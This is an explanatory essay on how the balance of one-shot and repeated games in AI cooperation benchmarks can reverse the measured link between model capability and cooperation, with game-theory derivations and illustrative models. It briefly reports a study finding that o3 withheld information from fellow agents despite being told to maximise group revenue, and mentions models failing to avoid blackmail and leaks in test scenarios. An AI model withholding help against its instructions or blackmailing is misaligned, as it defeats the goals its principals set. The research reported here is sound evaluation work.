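# How the mix of one-shot and repeated games changes the link between AI capability and cooperation scores

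## One-shot games, repeated games and cooperation scores

Researchers who study whether AI agents cooperate usually have them play games from economics. A game is a set of rules that gives each player a choice of actions and sets how many points everyone receives for each combination of choices. In the games discussed here, a player can give up some points to help the other players. Economists call this cooperation and the selfish alternative defection. An agent's *cooperation rate* is the share of its choices that are cooperative.

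Most of the agents in this research are language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Researchers compare the models' cooperation rates, often to see whether more capable models cooperate more or less than weaker ones. The answer may depend on the rules of the games the researchers choose.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

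In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the points in the version that Affonso (2026) used to test 25 language models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The first number in each cell goes to the player on the left.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
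| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection is the *dominant* action here, meaning that it earns more points whatever the partner does. A defector gets 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who care only about their own points will therefore both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Any game with payoffs in this order is a prisoner's dilemma, and the exact numbers vary from study to study.

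The prisoner's dilemma dates from early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Flood and Dresher persuaded a couple of colleagues to play a game with this structure one hundred times in a row. So the first experiment on the prisoner's dilemma had the same two people play each other repeatedly, which is a different problem from playing once. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists.

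The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each member decides whether to put money into a common pot, which the organiser multiplies and divides equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, uses a three-player version with a multiplier of 1.5. A dollar put into the pot returns $1.50 to the group but only 50 cents to the player who gave it, so keeping the dollar is the dominant choice.

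### One round, ten rounds or an unknown number

In a *one-shot game* the partners play once, so no later round can reward or punish the choice. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a choice counts as one-shot cooperation only if the two agents have no earlier interactions, no information about each other and no prospect of meeting again. Under these conditions the dominance argument applies in full, and a player who wants only points should defect.

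In a *repeated game*, the same partners play several rounds and see each other's past moves. This allows *reciprocity*, which means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The simplest reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

Much depends on whether the game has a *known horizon*, meaning that the players know when it will end. Suppose two players know they will play ten rounds. The tenth round is in effect a one-shot game, because nothing comes after it, so both should defect. Nothing in round nine can then affect round ten, so both should defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Economists call this backward induction. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) ran ten-round games in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*,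 and they accordingly treat defection as the rational choice both in single-shot play and in repeated play of known length.

However, the argument makes two strong assumptions, that each player cares only about points and that each expects the other to follow the same reasoning to its end. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, constant defection scores poorly. With the payoffs above, a player who defects in all ten rounds gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. A player who always cooperates gets 30. The best strategy is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which gets 32. So even when the number of rounds is known, a perfectly selfish player who judges the partner correctly may cooperate 90% of the time.

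Players who don't know which round will be the last cannot reason backwards from it. Researchers create this uncertainty with a *continuation probability*, the chance after each round that another follows. Tewolde and colleagues tell their models that this chance is 80%, which gives a game of five rounds on average. A player who defects against a reciprocating partner gains 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3) but risks losing 2 points in every later round in which the partner defects in return (1 instead of 3). If further rounds are likely enough, cooperation is the better choice even for a selfish player. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) report in their review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* that people cooperate more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas than in one-shot ones, and more still as the continuation probability rises.

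### How a language model gets a cooperation rate

Researchers present games to language models as text. Akata and colleagues write the payoff table as rules in plain sentences, add the history of play and end by asking which option the model chooses. They call the options "F" and "J", because words like "cooperate" and "betray" might influence the answer. The model replies with a single letter. A program then adds both players' choices and scores to the history and prompts the model again for the next round.

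Affonso follows the same scheme with a few more precautions. Each trial labels the two options with one of six pairs of neutral letters and presents them in random order, so that a model's bias toward a particular letter or the first option is not mistaken for cooperation. The prompt states that the game will last ten rounds. The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which the model chose the cooperative option.

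How to interpret a cooperation score depends partly on the goal that the prompt gives the model. Tewolde and colleagues instruct each model to maximise its own total points, so a model that defects in their one-shot games is partly following instructions. Affonso's sample prompt gives the payoffs and asks for a choice without naming any goal.

The partner also affects the cooperation rate. A player that reciprocates will look friendly with a friendly partner and hostile with a hostile one. Affonso's models face a range of opponents, including programs that always cooperate, programs that always defect and tit-for-tat. Even keeping the same partner can change the rate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human players cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and in 28.5% when the partners changed.

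### From several games to one score

A single game is a narrow test, so researchers often use several and average or weight the cooperation rates to get a *composite score*. Affonso's cooperation score covers ten games: four prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, three public goods games with different multipliers, a game about harvesting a shared resource, one about splitting a restaurant bill and one about whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. Some charts label this score a prisoner's dilemma rate, but the supplementary table gives it as the mean over all ten games. All ten games are repeated and the prompts announce the number of rounds, so the score doesn't cover one-shot games or games with an uncertain end.

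An average can weight some games more heavily than others in ways that are hard to see. Affonso's methods section lists thirteen fixed opponents for the prisoner's dilemma and only three generic ones for games without their own list. If the trials ran this way, a mean over trials gives the prisoner's dilemma extra weight, although nobody intended it.

Other composites do not count cooperative choices. Tewolde and colleagues average points over four games, after rescaling each game so that a player gets 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. An agent can therefore score well by exploiting others. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects against a cooperator scores (5 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 2, twice the score for mutual cooperation, with a cooperation rate of zero. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025)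 uses a third measure, the proportion of agents in an agent's group that play jointly cooperative strategies. All three measures could be called cooperation scores, and a model's rank may well differ between them.

### Capability, competence and disposition

*Capability* means a model's general ability as measured by benchmarks outside the games, such as tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming. Researchers relate it to another score by calculating a correlation across a set of models. *Safetywashing* (2024), for example, takes many capability benchmarks, extracts the dimension along which the models differ most and uses each model's position on it as its capability score. It then checks whether the models rank in the same order on a given safety benchmark. The same method would work for a cooperation score, where a positive correlation would mean that more capable models tend to cooperate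 more. Such correlations can be unreliable when there are few models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between one agent-safety measure and a standard knowledge test was 0.85 across the first nine models and 0.16 across twenty.

*Strategic competence* is the narrower ability to work out which action best serves a given goal in a game. A competent player sees that defection is dominant in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma but may be a serious mistake when the same partner will probably return. Competence does not determine the goal, so a competent player who wants the group to earn as much as possible will put money into the pot in a public goods game. Strategic competence plausibly grows with general capability, but this is an assumption, since a model could be excellent at programming and still reason badly about partners.

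*Cooperative disposition* is the willingness to benefit others at a cost to oneself, whether or not it pays later. Researchers already distinguish it from ability. For example, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses the cooperative dispositions that developers might want to give AI agents separately from the agents' cooperative capabilities. Economists have long tried to isolate the disposition in people. In the dictator game, a person receives some money and decides how much to share with an anonymous stranger they will never meet again, so they can't be repaid. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the offer, and then both get nothing. People give more in the ultimatum game, which, according to Perc and colleagues, measures strategic generosity instead of simple generosity.

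Definitions of cooperative disposition vary, which affects what a test should contain. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) scores cooperativeness from −3, an extreme refusal to collaborate, to +3, extreme over-cooperation. It limits cooperativeness to the drive to work together on mutual goals and classes one-sided charity separately, whereas the broader definition used here would include it. It is also unclear how stable a disposition current models have. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) expects future models to have more persistent dispositions, which suggests that today's cooperation rates may depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

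### The confound

Suppose a teacher wants to know which pupils are keen on reading, and counts how many library books each one finishes in a month. Fast readers will finish more books than slow readers who are just as keen. Reading speed is a *confound* because it affects the measurement but isn't what the teacher wants to measure. If the teacher instead records how many hours each pupil spends on one assigned book, fast readers will need fewer hours and so look less keen. If the teacher averages the two measures, being a fast reader could raise or lower a pupil's score, depending on how much weight each measure gets.

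Strategic competence may confound cooperation scores in the same way. If two models have the same weak disposition to help others, the better strategist should cooperate less in one-shot games, because it recognises more reliably that defection is the dominant action. It should cooperate more in repeated games with an uncertain end and a reciprocating partner, because it recognises that defection will lose it points later. The claim to examine is that the same gain in competence can raise or lower a composite score, depending on which games the score includes.

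The mix of games could even reverse the apparent trend, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a weaker model chooses more or less at random, cooperating 50% of the time in every game, while a stronger model cooperates 10% of the time in one-shot games and 90% of the time in repeated games with an uncertain end. A laboratory that tests both models on four one-shot games and one repeated game gets average scores of 50% for the weaker model and 26% for the stronger one, and concludes that cooperation falls as models improve. A second laboratory uses one one-shot game and four repeated games, gets 74% for the stronger model, and concludes the opposite. Both calculations are correct, and the models behave the same way in both laboratories.

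Published conclusions already differ in this way. Tewolde and colleagues begin with reports that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in games like the prisoner's dilemma, while Affonso reads the higher cooperation rates of Anthropic's larger models as a sign that cooperation may grow with a model's capacity. The choice of games may not explain this difference, since the models, prompts and opponents also varied. But a developer using either finding to predict how the next, stronger model will treat its partners would need to know how much of that finding came from the choice of games.

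## Why competence raises cooperation in some games and lowers it in others

Whether a better player cooperates more or less depends on which move is best in that game. Suppose for now that the player wants only its own points. Game theory then gives a fairly clear idea of which move earns the most in each type of game.

### One-shot games

Because defection is dominant in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player who understands the payoffs never cooperates. One who doesn't understand them may still cooperate, perhaps because it picks at random or follows a habit that works in everyday life, where people often meet again. Competence can therefore only lower the cooperation rate in this game or leave it at zero.

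Practice seems to lower people's cooperation in games that give them little reason to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played at least seven prisoner's dilemmas each. In games that were one-shot or so likely to stop that mutual cooperation could not hold, the share of people who cooperated in the first round fell from 34% in their first game to 14% by their seventh. Experience is not the same as general ability, but it is one way of getting better at a game.

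### Repeated games with an uncertain end

When another round may follow, the player has to weigh a gain now against losses later. The four payoffs are T for defecting against a cooperator (the temptation, here 5), R for mutual cooperation (the reward, 3), P for mutual defection (the punishment, 1) and S for cooperating with a defector (the "sucker's payoff", 0). Let δ be the continuation probability, and suppose the partner plays *grim trigger*, cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting for the rest of the game.

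A player who always cooperates gets R in every round. The second round takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so the expected total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects gets T once and P in every round after that, for an expected total of

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

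δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2 / 4 = 0.5. If the continuation probability is 0.8, cooperating earns 15 points on average and defecting earns 9. If it is 0.3, cooperating earns about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4. Grim trigger is the harshest punishment possible, so when the probability is below 0.5, mutual cooperation cannot be an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by switching alone.

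But permanent defection is still an equilibrium above 0.5. If the partner always defects, a player who cooperates loses a point each time and gains nothing later. Two highly competent players could therefore cooperate forever or defect forever without either making a mistake. More generally, the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes as equilibria of a repeated game.

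So a competent player also needs a belief about what its partner will do. The table shows the player's expected points when the continuation probability is 0.8 and both players choose between grim trigger and permanent defection.

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays grim trigger** | 15 | 4 |
| **Player always defects** | 9 | 5 |

The best reply to a cooperative partner is now to cooperate, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a *stag hunt*. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. It is a coordination game, meaning that the players do best by matching each other's choices.

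A common way to predict what players will do in a stag hunt is *risk dominance*. An action is risk dominant if it is the better choice for someone who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either action. Giving each column of the table a weight of one half, for any continuation probability, leads to a stricter threshold:

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S) / (T − S).

Here the threshold is 3 / 5 = 0.6. This formula includes the sucker's payoff S, which the earlier one did not. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains that a player who is certain of a cooperative partner can ignore S, while a player with any doubt must consider it. As the continuation probability rises, the player needs much less trust in its partner. At 0.55, it should cooperate only if it sees at least a 69% chance that the partner plays grim trigger, while at 0.8 a 14% chance is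 enough.

People roughly follow these thresholds, though with many exceptions. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, 56% cooperated at the start of their seventh game when cooperation was risk dominant and 16% when it was not. They also estimated that, in a game with slightly different payoffs, practice could raise or lower cooperation depending on the continuation probability. When that probability was about 0.1, the estimated cooperation rate fell from 49% in the first game to 20% in the fifteenth. When it was about 0.9, the rate rose from 62% to 81%. These estimates come from a fitted model, and the sample shrinks in the later games.

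Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, tested whether beliefs about the partner explain the choice between the two equilibria. In one setting, ongoing cooperation was below 1% without messages. When participants could exchange messages before the game, 95% cooperated at the start and 80% continued to do so. The payoffs and the continuation probability were the same, so the participants had presumably become more confident in each other. Messages had no lasting effect when the researchers changed the continuation probability so that cooperation was only barely an equilibrium.

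Simple learning programs also have trouble finding the cooperative equilibrium. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) simulated pairs of programs that learned by trial and error and remembered only the previous round. It covered only games where grim trigger is an equilibrium, yet in some of them the programs mostly learned to defect. A low cooperation rate in a game with an uncertain end therefore doesn't prove that a player is incompetent, since the player may have good reason to distrust its partner.

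### Repeated games with a known end

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two selfish players who reason by backward induction defect in every round if they know which round is the last, because a single round has only one equilibrium. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refundable Deposits* that a known end can be much less harmful to cooperation when the one-round game has several equilibria. The players can then reward earlier cooperation by choosing a better equilibrium in the final round and punish defection by choosing a worse one.

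Even in the prisoner's dilemma, backward induction requires more than both players being rational. Each must also know that the other is rational, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Lindgren and Verendel (2013) describe a well-known objection in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. If a partner cooperates in the first round, it is not following backward induction, and the theory gives no firm guidance on what to do next. Cooperating for a while might be more profitable.

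In the ten-round game against tit-for-tat, the player's total depends on when it starts to defect:

| Player's strategy | Points | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 0% |
| Defect from round 5 onwards | 22 | 40% |
| Defect from round 9 onwards | 30 | 80% |
| Defect only in round 10 | 32 | 90% |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 100% |

Each round of delay adds 2 points until the last round, when defecting is free because the partner has no chance to respond.

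Suppose the partner has worked this out too and plans to defect in round ten. The player does better to defect from round nine, which earns 30 points instead of 28. If the partner expects that, it should defect from round eight. Lindgren and Verendel note that no fixed rule for when to switch to defecting can be optimal, because a rule that switches one round earlier would beat it. Each extra step of reasoning removes one round of cooperation, which lowers the cooperation rate by 10 percentage points. So a little competence could raise cooperation in this game above the level of always defecting, but cooperation could fall again if both players are very competent. The players would also earn less, since each gets 28 points if both defect only in round ten and 10 points if both defect from the start.

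But the unravelling may never get going if one player has a small doubt about the other. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, consider two players, Row and Column. Column thinks there is a small probability, q, that Row is able to play only tit-for-tat. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If Row defects right after Column has cooperated, Column learns that Row is not a tit-for-tat player. Backward induction then applies, and both defect for the rest of the game.
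2. Column can try cooperating until Row defects. If Row is selfish, this costs Column at most one sucker's payoff. If Row plays tit-for-tat, Column gets the reward for mutual cooperation in every remaining round, so the expected benefit grows with the number of rounds left while the cost stays the same.
3. With enough rounds left, a selfish Row therefore earns more by imitating tit-for-tat than by taking the temptation payoff once and revealing itself.

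Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a limit that depends on the payoffs and on q but not on the length of the game, so selfish players will cooperate in most rounds of a long enough game. This holds even if Column knows that Row is selfish, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows.

The guarantee is weak for the short games that researchers give to language models. With the payoffs used here, it ensures that a selfish Row imitates tit-for-tat only while more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain. If q is 10%, more than 62 rounds must remain, and in a ten-round game q must be above 75% for the guarantee to apply at all. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are loose, so cooperation may well survive in shorter games.

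A simpler calculation suggests that a competent player needs only a little doubt that its partner will always defect before cooperation becomes worth trying. Suppose the partner either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. A player who follows tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32 points against the first type and 9 against the second. A player who always defects earns 14 and 10. The first strategy is better if the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is more than 1 in 19, or about 5%. This calculation leaves out partners who plan to stop cooperating early.

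Andreoni and Miller tested this reputation theory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it predicts people's behaviour well. Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

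### The player's default

These predictions describe what a competent player does. Whether competence raises or lowers the cooperation rate also depends on what a less competent player would have done.

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, have a simple model of this. A player starts with a default view of how much cooperation pays, which comes from experience outside the game. The player then thinks about the actual game and gets a noisy estimate of the true advantage of cooperating. The final judgement is a weighted average:

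judgement = λ × (estimate from the actual game) + (1 − λ) × (default view).

The weight λ is between 0 and 1 and is larger for players with higher cognitive ability, whose estimates are less noisy. The player cooperates if the judgement is above zero.

Suppose a weaker player has a λ of 0.2, a stronger one has a λ of 0.8, and both have a default view of +3 and so cooperate by habit. In a one-shot game with a cooperative partner, the true advantage of cooperating is −2. Without noise, the weaker player's judgement is +2 and the stronger player's is −1, so only the weaker one cooperates. In a game with a continuation probability of 0.8 and a grim-trigger partner, the true advantage is 15 − 9 = +6, and both cooperate.

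If the default view is −3 instead, both players defect in the one-shot game. In the repeated game, the weaker player's judgement is −1.2 and the stronger player's is +4.2, so only the stronger one cooperates. Competence therefore leads habitual cooperators to defect in one-shot games and habitual defectors to cooperate in repeated games. It has no effect in the other two cases.

A language model's default habit of cooperating or defecting could come from many sources, including the text it learned from and any training to be helpful. A model that chooses at random is halfway between the two habits, so competence could raise or lower its cooperation rate.

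Duffy and colleagues tested their theory by having people play 24 games against a computer program. The participants knew that the program played grim trigger, so they had no uncertainty about their partner. The payoffs made cooperation the better choice only when the continuation probability was above 0.5. Cooperation in the first round rose from 9.5% when that probability was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7, so people sometimes cooperated when they should have defected and sometimes defected when they should have cooperated. Contrary to the model, people with higher scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to start by cooperating and then defect, perhaps because they were trying to guess the last round. This doesn't help, since the chance of another round never changes. More able players may therefore cooperate less than they should in the later rounds of a game with an uncertain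 end.

### The partner

A competent player reciprocates only if the partner does. In *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, Wang and Lin (2019) prove that if the partner ignores earlier rounds, for example by choosing at random each time, the best reply is to defect in every round, however long the game lasts.

The best behaviour is very different with other partners. One of Wang and Lin's example partners cooperates 10% of the time if the player has just defected twice in a row and 90% of the time otherwise. The best reply is to alternate between cooperation and defection, so the player cooperates 50% of the time. Another partner in their paper is somewhat exploitative, but the player still does best by always cooperating, averaging 2 points per round while the partner averages 3.67.

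The choice of test opponents can therefore have as much effect as the choice of game. In a ten-round game, a selfish player that knew its opponent's strategy would cooperate 0% of the time with Affonso's always-cooperating program, 0% with the always-defecting one and 90% with tit-for-tat, for an average of 30%. A real player has to work out the opponent's strategy, and each test it makes also changes its cooperation rate.

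### The player's goal

So far, we have assumed that the player wants only its own points. If it also cares about its partner, competence can raise cooperation even in a one-shot game.

Suppose a player gives the partner's points a weight w, where 0 is complete selfishness and 1 counts both players' points equally. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w. If w is above two thirds, cooperating is worth more in both cases. A player with such a weight who defects in a one-shot game has made a mistake, and a more competent player with the same weight would be less likely to make it.

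Weaker concern for the partner can also make cooperation easier to sustain in repeated games. With w = 0.2, the player should still defect in a one-shot game, but the grim-trigger threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.37. Kreps and colleagues show that if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, the two may cooperate until near the end of a game of known length. But they may also defect throughout, because in this version each player cooperates only if it expects the other to do so.

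An agent's goal matters most when helping is free. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), groups of ten copies of the same language model worked on tasks over 20 rounds. Each task required pieces of information that other agents held. Sending a piece cost the sender nothing and earned it nothing, so a selfish agent had no reason either to help or to refuse. But the researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's revenue, so a competent agent that followed the instructions would always help.

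Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and the number of tasks completed was only 0.16. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a program that cooperated perfectly, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

Yadav and colleagues then automated half of the exchange to find out what was going wrong. When a program answered all requests for information, o3 reached 95% of the perfect score, so it could clearly request information and complete tasks. When the program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. They conclude that o3 was withholding information. They may be right, but the automation could have changed more than they intended. In the ordinary version, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, yet it reached only 17% of the perfect score when the program made the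 requests, perhaps because it coped badly with the larger number of messages.

The table below shows how competence is predicted to affect the cooperation rate of a selfish player whose partner is willing to reciprocate. The prisoner's dilemmas use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A competent player who wanted to maximise everyone's total payoff would cooperate in every row, except perhaps in coordination games such as the stag hunt, where cooperating alone may help nobody.

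| Game | Best choice for a competent selfish player | Effect if weaker players usually cooperate | Effect if weaker players usually defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Lower | None |
| Uncertain end, continuation probability below 0.5 | Defect | Lower | None |
| Uncertain end, continuation probability above 0.6 | Cooperate, unless it strongly distrusts the partner | None, or lower if it tries to guess the last round | Higher |
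| Known end, early rounds | Cooperate if the partner may be playing tit-for-tat | None, or lower if both players reason back from the end | Higher |
| Known end, final round | Defect | Lower | None |
| Coordination game such as the stag hunt | Match the partner's expected choice | None, or lower if it distrusts the partner | Higher if it trusts the partner |
| Costless help | Either | No prediction | No prediction |

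## How the choice of games sets the sign in a composite score

If competence raises cooperation in some games and lowers it in others, its effect on the average cooperation score depends on how much weight each kind of game gets. A simple linear model makes this precise. The loadings, scores and AI models in the worked examples below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real system.

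### A linear model of cooperation

Write a model's cooperation rate in game g as

C_g = b_g + d_g × D + k_g × K + e_g.

D is the model's cooperative disposition and K is its capability, both measured in standard deviations from the average of the models compared. A model with K = 0 has average capability, and one with K = 1 is more capable than most. The baseline b_g is the rate for a model that is average on both traits. The *disposition loading* d_g is the change in the rate per unit of disposition, and the *capability loading* k_g is the change per unit of capability with disposition held fixed. The noise e_g covers everything else, such as a model's odd reaction to the wording of one prompt.

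For example, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma might have a baseline of 0.30 and a capability loading of −0.25. A model with average disposition and K = 1 would cooperate about 5% of the time. In a repeated game with a baseline of 0.50 and a capability loading of +0.15, the same model would cooperate about 65% of the time.

The model treats capability as a single number, which is a fair simplification for language models so far. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. But the simplification may be getting less accurate. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one dimension explained 92% of the variance in four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began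 to specialise in reasoning. The later group has only four models, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

If game g has weight w_g and the weights sum to 1, the composite score is

Σ w_g b_g + (Σ w_g d_g) × D + (Σ w_g k_g) × K + noise.

The composite's capability loading is therefore the weighted average of the games' capability loadings, so changing the weights can change its sign.

### The share of one-shot games at which the sign changes

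Suppose every one-shot game has the same negative loading, k_O, and every repeated game has the same positive loading, k_R. If one-shot games get a share s of the total weight, the composite's loading is

s × k_O + (1 − s) × k_R.

Setting this to zero and solving for s gives the share at which the sign changes:

s* = k_R / (k_R − k_O).

With loadings of +0.15 and −0.25, this is 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375.

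| Share of weight on one-shot games | Capability loading of the composite (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 0% | +0.15 |
| 25% | +0.05 |
| 37.5% | 0 |
| 50% | −0.05 |
| 100% | −0.25 |

A ten-game test has a loading of +0.03 with three one-shot games and −0.01 with four, so replacing one repeated game with a one-shot game is enough to reverse the trend. Equal numbers of both types would make the test neutral only if the two types' loadings were the same size, and nobody knows their sizes before measuring them.

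The linear model also fails near the ends of the scale, because a cooperation rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the baselines are 0.30 and 0.50, as above, the loadings are unchanged, and the two types have equal weight. As K goes from −1 to 3 in steps of one, the repeated rate rises from 35% to 95%. The one-shot rate falls from 55% to 30% to 5%, then stays at zero. The composite is 45%, 40%, 35%, 40% and 47.5%. So on the same test, cooperation would fall with capability among weaker models and rise among stronger ones.

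### A six-game test

Researchers rarely know a composite's capability loading. They usually see a correlation across models, which also depends on disposition and noise. For example, suppose that disposition and capability are independent and each have a variance of 1, and that six games each have a disposition loading of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.5. The capability loading is −0.5 in one-shot games and +0.5 in repeated ones. Each game's rescaled rate has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.

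If m of the six games are one-shot, the sum of the six scores is

3D + (3 − m)K + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 6 × 0.5 = 3. The variance of the sum is 9 + (3 − m)² + 3, so its correlation with capability is

(3 − m) / √(12 + (3 − m)²).

Its correlation with disposition has the same denominator and a numerator of 3.

| One-shot games | Repeated games | Correlation with capability | Correlation with disposition |
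|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.28 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.65 | 0.65 |

A score from six repeated games measures capability and disposition equally well. Adding more repeated games helps very little, because it averages out the noise but not the capability part. The correlation with disposition can therefore never exceed 0.71. Adding games does help when the test is balanced. Sixty games, half one-shot and half repeated, would give a correlation with disposition of 0.98.

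The zero in the fourth row can mislead too. In the balanced test, the average of the three one-shot games correlates with capability at −0.61, and the average of the three repeated games correlates with it at +0.61. A researcher who looked only at the total might conclude that capability has nothing to do with cooperation, even though it strongly affects every game in the test. *Safetywashing* treats correlations with capability below 0.40 as low, and every row of the table with two, three or four one-shot games would fall into that category.

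This kind of cancellation happens in real tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared eight safety benchmarks across 134 language models. Two of them, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, give higher scores for refusing harmful requests. A third, OR-Bench-Hard, gives higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses readily does well on the first two and badly on OR-Bench-Hard. The average correlation between pairs of these three benchmarks was −0.18. It rose to +0.78 when the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that a higher score meant more refusal on all three.

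Reversing scores would not fix a cooperation test, however. The refusal benchmarks mostly share one tendency, strictness, while scores in cooperation games depend on both capability and disposition. If a researcher reversed the one-shot scores in the balanced six-game test, the effects of capability would add together and the effects of disposition would cancel. The resulting score would correlate at 0.87 with capability and zero with disposition.

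Capability can also correlate in opposite directions with two outcomes that a developer might want to combine. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, models with higher scores on knowledge tests did better on simulated retail tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The negative correlation is shaky, since it shrank to −0.16 when the panel grew from 21 models to 40.

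With about 20 models, the researchers could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. In the six-game example, 20 models would be enough to detect the link with capability if all six games were of one type, but probably not if even one were of the other type. Small samples can also produce spurious correlations. Two of the safety benchmarks had a correlation of only +0.02 across 18 models, but in a quarter of random groups of seven it was at least 0.5 in either direction.

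### What factor analysis would find

Instead of choosing weights, a researcher could try to estimate the underlying traits from the data. *Factor analysis* looks for a few hidden variables that could explain why scores on different tests correlate. A closely related method, *principal component analysis*, finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, called the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. A *general factor*, meaning a single trait that makes an agent cooperate more in every game, should appear as a large first component.

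In the six-game example, two games of the same type have a correlation of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, because disposition and capability each move both scores in the same direction. Two games of different types have a correlation of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, because capability moves their scores in opposite directions, which cancels the contribution from disposition.

With six repeated games, every correlation is therefore 0.5. The first component is a plain average of the six games and explains 58% of the variance, while each of the others explains about 8%. Disposition and capability each account for half of what the games share, so what looks like a general cooperative trait is a *spurious general factor*. The 58% slightly overstates the shared variance because the first component includes some noise. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), factor models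 avoid this by including a separate error term. Here a factor model would find that the games share 50% of their variance, but it would still mix the two traits.

Krakauer uses research on human intelligence to distinguish a statistical pattern from its cause. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but this does not show that a single mental ability is responsible, since tests that draw on overlapping sets of abilities would produce the same pattern.

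With three games of each type, the method now finds two uncorrelated components that explain 33% each, typically one for the one-shot games and one for the repeated games. Disposition still affects all six games equally, because the example was built that way, but a researcher who saw these components would naturally conclude that there is no general cooperative trait and that one-shot and repeated cooperation are unrelated. Disposition is here a *hidden general factor*. The sum of all six games, which measures disposition, and the difference between the two types, which measures capability, would describe the data just as well as the two components, so the correlations alone give no reason to prefer either description.

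If capability had a stronger effect than disposition, the two types of game would be negatively correlated. If disposition loadings were 0.4, capability loadings were 0.6 in absolute value, and each game still had a total variance of 1, the first component would be the difference between repeated and one-shot cooperation. It would explain 44% of the variance and would not reflect disposition.

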